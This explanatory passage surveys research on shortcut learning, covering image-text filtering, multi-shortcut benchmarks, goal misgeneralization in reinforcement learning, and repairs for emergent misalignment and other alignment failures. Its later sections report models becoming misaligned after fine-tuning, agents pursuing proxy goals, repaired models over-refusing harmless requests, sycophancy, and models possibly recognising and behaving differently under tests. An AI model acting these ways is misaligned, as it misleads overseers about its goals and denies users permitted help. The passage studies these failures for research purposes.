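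| Filter | Small, pairs kept | Small, ImageNet | Small, all tasks | Medium, pairs kept | Medium, ImageNet | Medium, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8M | 2.5 | 13.2 | 128M | 17.6 | 25.8 |
| LAION's filter | 1.3M | 3.1 | 13.3 | 13M | 23.0 | 29.2 |
| Highest 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8M | 5.1 | 16.4 | 38M | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Text-Match | 3.5M | 5.7 | 17.3 | 34M | 29.4 | 34.3 |
| T-MARS | 2.5M | 6.4 | 17.9 | 25M | 33.0 | 36.1 |
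| T-MARS and C-SSFT | 2.3M | 6.5 | 18.0 | 23M | 33.8 | 36.2 |

On the medium pool, T-MARS beat the plain similarity filter by 5.7 points on ImageNet and 3.3 points across all tasks. The 6.5 points that Maini and colleagues highlight are for T-MARS combined with C-SSFT. On the small pool, every model performed so poorly that the differences have little practical meaning.

In separate tests on LAION data, the gain over no further filtering grew with pool size. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was 3.6 points with 16 million pairs, 4.8 with 32 million and 6.1 with 64 million. Keeping the higher-similarity half without masking the text lowered accuracy slightly at all three sizes, so the gain depended on masking. Maini and colleagues expect the gains to continue at larger scales, but their largest pool had 128 million pairs, about 1% of CommonPool.

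### What the filters throw away

No experiment compares T-MARS under the same conditions with dropping every picture that contains text. Text-Match is the nearest equivalent, but it is milder because it keeps pictures whose text doesn't match the caption. The 500 hand-sorted pairs give some idea of the difference. Dropping every picture with text would remove all 96 pictures in which both the text and the visual content matched the caption, while Text-Match kept 21 of them and T-MARS kept 46. T-MARS also removed 95 of the 103 pictures in which only the text matched the caption.

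T-MARS was much less precise than this suggests, however. It removed 250 of the 500 pairs, including 76 of the 234 whose pictures had no text and matched their captions. With the 50 it removed from the mixed group, this means that at least half of the discarded pictures showed something their captions described. Maini and colleagues used a setting on LAION that always drops half of the pairs, and only about a quarter matched by text alone or not at all, so T-MARS had to discard some pictures that matched their captions. Accuracy still improved, perhaps because the remaining captions fit their pictures better. The training budget was also fixed, so the model saw each remaining pair more often.

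Maini and colleagues measured what each kind of picture contributes by adding artificial examples to a training set of 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures. Pictures whose visual content matched the caption helped about equally whether they contained matching text, random text or none. Pictures in which only the text matched the caption did as much harm as pictures with wrong captions. However, the researchers made these by writing the caption on an unrelated picture, so the caption was wrong for everything but the text, and a real book cover may do less harm.

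Unlike the random text in the experiment, a real watermark can become a shortcut for a particular class, like the Chinese characters on ImageNet's cartons. With those characters masked, the image still shows a carton and matches the caption "carton", so T-MARS would keep the original, and the new model would train on it with its watermark. T-MARS removes pairs in which the image matches the caption mainly because of its text, so an engineer who is worried about a specific watermark needs a detector for it or a repair after training.

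Filtering out text also weakens a model's ability to read. Lin and colleagues pre-trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on 3 million image-text pairs and then fine-tuned it for each task. The table shows its question-answering accuracy and, for image search, how often the right image ranked first, both in percent.

| Pre-training pictures | Questions about photographs | Questions about text in pictures | Search, ordinary photographs | Search, pictures with text |
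|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 71.1 | 15.4 | 48.9 | 56.3 |
| None with text | 71.2 | 13.7 | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| All with text | 68.9 | 19.1 | 42.9 | 70.1 |

Removing images with text from the training data improved results on ordinary photographs by about a point at most, but it cut the success rate of searches for pictures with text almost in half, and fine-tuning did not make up for this. That is a poor trade-off for a general-purpose model, but it makes more sense for a CLIP model that will only recognise objects, where the gain on ImageNet was about five points and written labels can cause errors. T-MARS should reduce reading ability less than removing every image with text, since it keeps some images whose text matches the caption. Maini and colleagues concentrated on visual recognition, and their main results include no test like the questions about text.

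### Current practice

The makers of large public datasets still leave most of these decisions to users. Lee and colleagues report that CommonPool's makers removed duplicates but did little other filtering, and they estimate that 9% to 13% of its images have watermarks. People had downloaded it more than 2 million times by July 2025. LAION has replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B, which omits links to suspected child sexual abuse material that outside organisations had identified up to July 2024. LAION made this revision for safety and legal reasons, not to remove text or watermarks. It describes the new version as reference data for training open models such as OpenCLIP.

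Much less is known about commercial models. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data for CLIP or its image generator DALL-E, so outsiders can't check how the company treated text in pictures.

Public datasets consist of links, some of which stop working. Lee and colleagues could still download 9.8 million of the 12.8 million pairs in CommonPool's small version. A website's owner can also replace the picture at a link, so that the stored watermark score describes the old picture. It is safer to recompute the scores on the downloaded files and check a random sample by hand, including pictures that the filter did not flag.

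## Two shortcuts at once: UrbanCars and ImageNet-W

Most of the tests so far measure a repair only on the shortcut it targets. Networks often use several shortcuts. The one Rieger and colleagues trained, for example, relied on rulers as well as coloured patches. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on others that nobody is testing for. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) measures how often this happens.

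### Two cues and three gaps

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car into the middle of a scene and a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is either urban (an alley, a crosswalk) or rural (a forest road), and the second object is either urban (a fire hydrant, a stop sign) or rural (a cow, a horse).

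In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%, or about 20 images. In the test set, all eight combinations of car type, background and object are equally common.

Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images where both cues fail, so it can't show which shortcut a repair has affected. Li and colleagues instead compare each kind of image with the in-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups by their share of the training data:

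$$a_{\text{ID}}=0.9025\,a_{\text{match}}+0.0475\,a_{\text{bg}}+0.0475\,a_{\text{obj}}+0.0025\,a_{\text{both}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{bg}}$ is the accuracy on images where only the background is misleading, $a_{\text{obj}}$ is the accuracy where only the object is misleading, and $a_{\text{both}}$ is the accuracy where both are. The background gap is $a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{ID}}$, the object gap is $a_{\text{obj}}-a_{\text{ID}}$, and the combined gap is $a_{\text{both}}-a_{\text{ID}}$. A gap of −15 means that accuracy on those images is 15 points lower than $a_{\text{ID}}$.

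An ordinary ResNet-50 had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%, a background gap of −15.3 points and an object gap of −11.2 points. Its combined gap was −69.2 points, so it classified 28.4% of the images correctly when both cues were misleading, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Repairs with labels for one shortcut or both

The first comparison covers four methods that use shortcut labels in training: Group DRO, subsampling, last-layer retraining and domain-independent training. Domain-independent training learns separate class scores for each value of the shortcut.

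| Labels | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| | Group DRO | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| | Domain-independent | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| | Subsampling | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Background | Ordinary training | 97.8 | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
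| | Group DRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| | Domain-independent | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| | Subsampling | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| | Group DRO | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| | Domain-independent | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| | Subsampling | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
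| | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

Ordinary training appears three times because the labels also determined when to stop training.

With labels for both shortcuts, every method narrowed all three gaps, but a network with narrow gaps can still be inaccurate. Subsampling had to cut every group to about ten images, which left 80 for training, and its in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%.

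When given labels for only one shortcut, every method widened the gap for the other. Using background labels widened the object gap by 15.6 points with Group DRO, 15.7 with domain-independent training, 25.1 with subsampling and 2.3 with last-layer retraining. Using object labels widened the background gap by 16.0, 20.7, 44.8 and 3.7 points, respectively.

Even so, accuracy on images where both cues were misleading rose in all eight of these runs. With background labels, for example, Group DRO raised it from 29.3% to 39.5%. The new errors were on images with one misleading cue, most of which the ordinary network had classified correctly. Testing only on images with two misleading cues would have made all eight repairs look like improvements.

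Li and colleagues describe last-layer retraining as the more conservative choice because it widened the other gap the least. However, it also narrowed the labelled gap the least, by only 4.8 points for the background and 2.4 for the object. They refitted the layer on training images, which Kirichenko and colleagues had found to work much worse than held-out images, so a stronger version might also have larger side effects.

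### Repairs without labels

The next table covers methods that use no shortcut labels to train the model, although Li and colleagues still used labels for both shortcuts to decide when to stop training. Mixup blends pairs of images, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, Cutout erases a rectangle, and AugMix combines distorted copies of an image. Spectral decoupling penalises large class scores. CF+F greys out the car in some copies of an image and replaces its surroundings with noise in others. The remaining methods try to infer the shortcut from how a network learns or, like JTT, from its mistakes. For JTT and EIIL, the table gives the number of epochs used to train the first network.

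| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Gap that widened, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | – |
| Mixup | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 | Neither |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 | Background, 29.7 |
| Cutout | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 | Background, 0.5 |
| AugMix | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 | Object, 0.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 | Neither |
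| CF+F | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 | Background, 0.7 |
| LfF | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 | Object, 7.2 |
| JTT, 1 epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 | Object, 2.1 |
| JTT, 2 epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 | Background, 8.0 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 | Object, 13.5 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 | Background, 6.2 |
| DebiAN | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 | Neither |

Li and colleagues count every widening of a gap as amplification, but the increases for Cutout, AugMix and CF+F are too small to mean much. They report a test set of 500 images, so each gap is computed from about 125 images, and one image changes it by 0.8 points. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports 1,000 images for the same dataset, but even then these increases would amount to only one or two images. Averaging over six training runs does make the figures somewhat steadier.

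The CutMix change is far too large to be chance. It also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.9% to 47.4%. CutMix labels a combined image according to the area each source covers, and Li and colleagues suggest that this teaches the network to favour whatever fills most of the picture, which is usually the background.

The results for JTT and EIIL depend on when the first network stops training. After one epoch, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes after one epoch were therefore mostly on images with a misleading background, and correcting for them widened the object gap. After two epochs, the effect reversed. JTT hardly changed either gap when its first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs, as on Waterbirds.

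### A carton watermark on every picture

ImageNet-W tests whether networks rely on a shortcut that arose by accident. Li and colleagues put six semi-transparent Chinese characters, which spell "shortcut" three times, across the middle of every ImageNet validation picture. They present the watermark in the "carton" class as a new discovery, but Anders and colleagues had already described it in 2020. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has the original watermark, so ordinary testing can't reveal that a network relies on it.

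The ImageNet-W gap is the change in accuracy over all classes when the watermark is present. The carton gap is the change in accuracy on cartons, which rises if the watermark helps the network recognise them. The last column below gives the rise in the average predicted probability of "carton" over all pictures, in percentage points.

| Network | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Rise in "carton" probability |
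|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 | 7.56 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 | 0.82 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 | 0.43 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14 | 3.6 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 88.5 | −3.1 | +18 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's dataset | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 | 0.03 |

Across the 19 networks in the main comparison, the average ImageNet-W gap was −10.7 and the average carton gap was +26.7. Larger networks and larger training sets usually reduced the harm but never eliminated it. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION's data too, which could explain why CLIP models respond to the watermark.

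The ImageNet-W gap also includes errors unrelated to cartons. OpenAI's CLIP lost 4.4 points of accuracy while its average "carton" probability barely changed, so the watermark must have disturbed it in other ways. When Li and colleagues wrote the watermark in English, ResNet-50 lost 6.4 points of accuracy overall and gained 8 on carton images. With Japanese text, it lost 2.7 and gained 18. They chose Chinese text for ImageNet-W partly because it produced the largest gaps, so the averages should not be read as typical of watermarks.

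### Augmentations that favoured the watermark

Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on original and altered ImageNet pictures to see whether repairs for other shortcuts affect watermark reliance. They measured texture reliance by the drop in accuracy on pictures repainted in artistic styles (Stylized ImageNet) and on drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R). They measured background reliance by the drop in accuracy when a picture's background came from a random class instead of the picture's own class.

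| Training | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Stylized gap | Renditions gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −56.2 | −5.2 |
| Style transfer | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −53.2 | −5.7 |
| Swapped backgrounds | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −54.5 | −4.7 |
| AugMix | −23.4 | +38 | −68.5 | −54.9 | −5.9 |
| Random watermarks | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −56.2 | −5.3 |
| Last-layer ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −54.9 | −3.8 |

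Style transfer and AugMix reduced texture reliance, and swapped backgrounds reduced background reliance, but all three raised the carton gap, probably because the watermark remained readable in the training pictures. Style transfer repaints surfaces but leaves the characters' strokes legible, sometimes more so than before. Swapping the background leaves the watermark in place because it lies over the carton.

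This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. *SwordBench* (2026) confirms that ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so each carton picture changes the result by two points and the increases represent three or four pictures. Swapped backgrounds and AugMix actually narrowed the overall ImageNet-W gap. A network trained entirely on stylised pictures had a wider carton gap than an ordinary one (+52 against +40) but a narrower ImageNet-W gap (−17.3 against −26.6). Both measures worsened for RobustViT, a method that trains a Vision Transformer to focus on the object. It narrowed the background gap from −5.4 to −5.0, but widened the ImageNet-W gap from −6.7 to −7.4 and the carton gap from +26 to at least +30.

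### One last layer for each shift

Li and colleagues' own repair, the last-layer ensemble, is a response to augmentations that interfere with each other. Instead of training one final layer on every kind of altered picture, it trains a separate final layer, or head, for each kind and one for unaltered pictures. Another small classifier predicts which kind of alteration a picture shows. If $z_d(x)$ are the class scores from head $d$ and $P(d\mid x)$ is the predicted probability of alteration $d$, the combined scores are

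$$z(x)=\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,z_d(x).$$

For a watermarked picture, the head trained on watermarks should therefore get most of the weight. If the whole network is being trained, the method blocks the small classifier's gradient from reaching the earlier layers, so that training this classifier does not make those layers represent the shortcuts more strongly.

On UrbanCars, the ensemble has three heads: one for original images, one for images with a background from the other class, and one for images with an object from the other class. Its in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, with a background gap of −2.1, an object gap of −2.7 and a combined gap of −5.9. The method needs no shortcut labels, but creating the altered images required exact outlines of the cars and objects. Training the whole network was also essential, as the combined gap was −43.3 with the earlier layers frozen.

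On ImageNet, the four-head ensemble narrowed every gap in the table compared with ordinary training. The small classifier contributed much of the watermark result. When Li and colleagues simply averaged the four heads, the ImageNet-W gap was −17.8 and the carton gap was +36. The ensemble therefore depends on recognising the watermark and switching to a suitable head. Recognition was relatively easy in this test because the training watermarks used random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters.

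The ensemble requires the shortcut types to be known in advance, since someone has to design an alteration for each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify a shortcut that was left out, and they recommend identifying the shortcuts first. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images with no specified shift, its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 63.5% for ordinary training.

### Later tests

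Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose *MiMu*, a repair for Transformers that does not require knowing the shortcuts. They first train a source network with an added penalty on the squared error of its predicted probabilities, which discourages confident mistakes. They then train a second network to imitate the source network's outputs. As it trains, they hide a random 10% to 20% of its attention positions and align the rest with the source network's attention, so that the second network can't depend on one fixed region.

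They argue that the cues in UrbanCars are unrealistic because their size and position never change. Their own test uses ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet. They gave each class its own watermark word, such as "Copyright", and varied its size, colour and position. The table shows accuracy when the test pictures have random backgrounds, watermarks from other classes, or both.

| Training of ViT-Large | Ordinary test | Random background | Wrong watermark | Both |
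|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| JTT | 98.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MiMu, source network only | 97.5% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| MiMu | 97.8% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

MiMu improved accuracy on all three altered sets, and most of the gain came from the penalty on confident mistakes. None of the nine other repairs, which included Mixup, CutMix, LfF and EIIL, changed accuracy on any of these sets by more than 0.6 points. The clear trade-offs seen on UrbanCars did not appear here, but a repair that barely reduces reliance on either shortcut is unlikely to shift much reliance to the other. Zhao and colleagues did not test MiMu on UrbanCars or compare it with the last-layer ensemble.

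There are few direct replications. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) found the same kind of trade-off in deep networks trained on other images with several planted shortcuts, and tested a new repair on UrbanCars. SwordBench includes a test also called ImageNet-W, but it uses a different text watermark for each class, so its scores are not comparable with the carton results.

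## Repairing learned proxy goals: how far the comparison holds

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. Like a classifier, the agent can learn a stand-in for what its designers wanted. This proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in some later situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They compare this failure to classifiers relying on unreliable features, but consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax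 Regret*, also liken the failure to shortcut learning, with a reward function as the shortcut.

### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running to the end and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor learning to get the coin.

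To repair this, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Changing 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem, and changing more helped further. They describe this as making the training levels more diverse. It also resembles pasting a watermark into images of every class, since in both cases the cue remains but is no longer enough to determine the correct answer.

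In Delzer and Bender's image datasets, a 2% share of contrary examples was far too small. One likely reason for the difference from CoinRun is that 2% there is about 2,000 levels, but in most of the image datasets it was only eight pictures per rare group.

The 2% figure doesn't apply to every game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games. In one, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and ordinary training taught it to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. Another game also needed about 10%, and the third only 1%. But the new positions don't have to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each CoinRun level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

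Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to repair a learned proxy goal in *CoinRun* without any new reward information. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right. Their algorithm compared the training images with unrewarded images from 50 new levels and produced two candidate goals, roughly "reach the right" and "reach the coin". A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

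Like the teacher in Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the person supplies a judgement that the training data lack. The repaired agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the problem is too strong. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

### Searching for the levels where the goals differ

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why ordinary training can leave a proxy goal in place. Suppose each level has a return (total reward, with later rewards counting for less) between 0 and 1, and the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour in only 1% of levels. An agent that follows the proxy then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this agent.

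They propose to minimise regret instead, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) in level $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the policy can observe the whole level and training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any later mix of the same levels.

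The regret method resembles Group DRO, although this comparison is an inference that the researchers do not make themselves. Both give more weight to the cases where the model does worst. The regret method also measures returns against the best achievable return, which prevents impossible levels from dominating the training. The main practical difference is that Group DRO needs a list of groups, while the regret method searches for the difficult levels itself.

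In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods the researchers tested worked when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the underlying levels. In a game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable return from the agent's own earlier attempts, which were misleading. When no underlying level separated the two goals, the search could find such levels only if the program could create them by editing existing ones. Group DRO has the same difficulty when a group is empty, as with Nauta and colleagues' skin lesions.

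### Removing a direction while a language model trains

Fine-tuning can also teach a language model something its trainers did not intend. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions, for example about ethics or history. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe this effect, called emergent misalignment, as shortcut learning. In their account, every training example combined the task of writing insecure code with the persona of someone concealing malice, and the model learned both. They cite a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same code as educational and the wider misalignment did not appear.

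Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), applies projection to this problem. As Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe it, the method first requires identifying a direction that corresponds to the unwanted concept. It then projects this direction out of the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, much like projective ClArC with further training.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that projection removes the concept even where the model has a legitimate use for it. Their own method, GRASP, blocks only new reliance on it. They first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix. They then find the pair of length-1 vectors $u$ and $v$ that accounts for the largest part of this change, where $v$ is a direction in the layer's input and $u$ a direction in its output. Finally, they discard the fine-tuned model,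 start again from the original, and replace the gradient $G$ at every step with

$$G'=G-(u^\top Gv)\,uv^\top.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are both $(1,0)$, this sets the top left entry of $G$ to zero. A weight of 0.3 in that position would stay at 0.3 under plain gradient descent, so the model would keep what it had already learned there.

GRASP needs no labels to find the direction, but it does need assumptions about the data. The unwanted factor must push the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task must spread its effect over many directions. If $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the true directions of the unwanted factor, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

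$$|u^\top u_S|\,|v^\top v_S|\ge 1-\frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt r}$$

apart from a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ is the strength of the task's average push, $\bar\alpha$ is that of the unwanted factor, and $r$ is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the unwanted push is five times as strong and the task covers 16 directions, the bound is $1-2/(5\cdot4)=0.9$. With a narrow task, the largest change may be the task itself, and GRASP would then block what the trainers wanted. Someone still has to inspect the direction and decide whether to remove it.

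The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code. One version of CAFT finds its directions with principal component analysis (PCA), and the other uses a sparse autoencoder. The "labelled direction" rows use GRASP's gradient step with a direction calculated from judge-labelled answers. Task performance is the share of code completions with a security flaw, because the model was fine-tuned to write insecure code.

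| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded | Misaligned, all answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, PCA | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

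GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and, after three epochs, kept most of the task performance. Longer training accounts for part of its lead over CAFT, since after two epochs its task score was between those of the two CAFT versions. Judging by the first two columns, more than nine tenths of the answers counted as misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning must also have been incoherent, which is a reason for caution about what "misaligned" means here.

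GRASP's advantage was less clear in two smaller tests. In a model trained on subtly wrong medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%, while a variant of CAFT that used GRASP's direction reduced them to 1.3%. However, the CAFT variant followed the style of the training data more closely (2.85 out of 5, against 2.28). The other test used right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP limited the rise to 0.397. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the financial advice worse, lowering its score from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that GRASP improved the advice, but this is true only in comparison with ordinary fine-tuning.

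### Repairing ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests repairs for ten failures that researchers already know how to measure. The failures include deception, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth). For each failure, software agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the model trained with the best method also outscored the original model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen.

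Some of these methods resemble image repairs, though this comparison is again an inference. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 55% used matched pairs, such as the same scenario with and without pressure from a user. Matched pairs make the surface cue uninformative, as pasting a watermark into every class does. For sycophancy, however, ordinary supervised training on freely constructed data closed only 4.5% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the agents closed 26.4% when they could use any method. Their best method made a less sycophantic version of the model by pushing its activations away from a sycophancy direction, then trained the model to imitate that version. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

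All ten models scored lower on following precise instructions after repair, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues accepted these losses because each was within the margin of error, but they acknowledge that their check can only rule out a collapse in the models' abilities and can't rule out smaller losses.

Repairs aimed at one benchmark did not carry over to others. In a test on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised for. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

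Even the successful tests with several benchmarks give little evidence about failures outside the list. Chen and colleagues chose the unseen benchmarks to test the same mechanism in new situations. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, for example, and warn that a repair for one may not work for the other. They also note that the agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because the failure is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

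### Where the comparison weakens

The researchers cited here draw the general comparison between learned proxy goals and shortcut learning, but the points below about which image-classifier repairs carry over to proxy goals are inferences from their results.

An insertion test works when an engineer can add the cue without changing anything else, as with a watermark, a coin or a user's opinion in a prompt. A broad aim such as gaining power can't be inserted this way. The engineer has to construct a situation in which that aim and the intended one lead to different actions, and must know which action is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the engineer can do both, and they acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

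Listing groups is also harder for an agent, because its possible situations do not divide naturally by class and artifact. Searching for high-regret levels removes the need for a list, but only within the range of levels that the program can generate.

Some evidence suggests that repairing one proxy can leave another, as with the second shortcut in UrbanCars. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked only the labelled direction in the insecure-code test, misalignment returned after a second epoch. They attribute this to the model encoding the same persona along new directions, so it is closer to an incomplete repair than to a new proxy. CoinRun is a clearer case of two proxies in one system. One part of the agent chooses actions, and another, called the critic, estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco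 and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Correcting the critic's estimates would therefore not necessarily correct the agent's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues looked for such trade-offs by having agents repair ten safety problems at once in two larger models. Of the repaired versions they scored, 116 of 340 for one model and 141 of 227 for the other improved on all ten measures, so repairing one of these problems did not require leaving another unrepaired. The more serious side effect was that many versions refused harmless requests. Refusing more often is an easy way to raise every safety score, much as following a watermark is an easy way to raise accuracy. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected such versions, but they would not have caught a side effect they had not thought to measure.

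A capable system might also behave differently when tested. An image classifier may respond differently to a pasted artifact than to a real one, but a language model may be able to recognise from the conversation that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected repaired versions that showed more signs of this than the original model. Their score is based on what the model writes and is highest when the model states unprompted that it is being tested, so it could miss recognition that the model does not put into words. None of these experiments shows a model concealing a proxy goal during a test, but the possibility makes a good test result weaker evidence of repair in a capable language model than in an image classifier.
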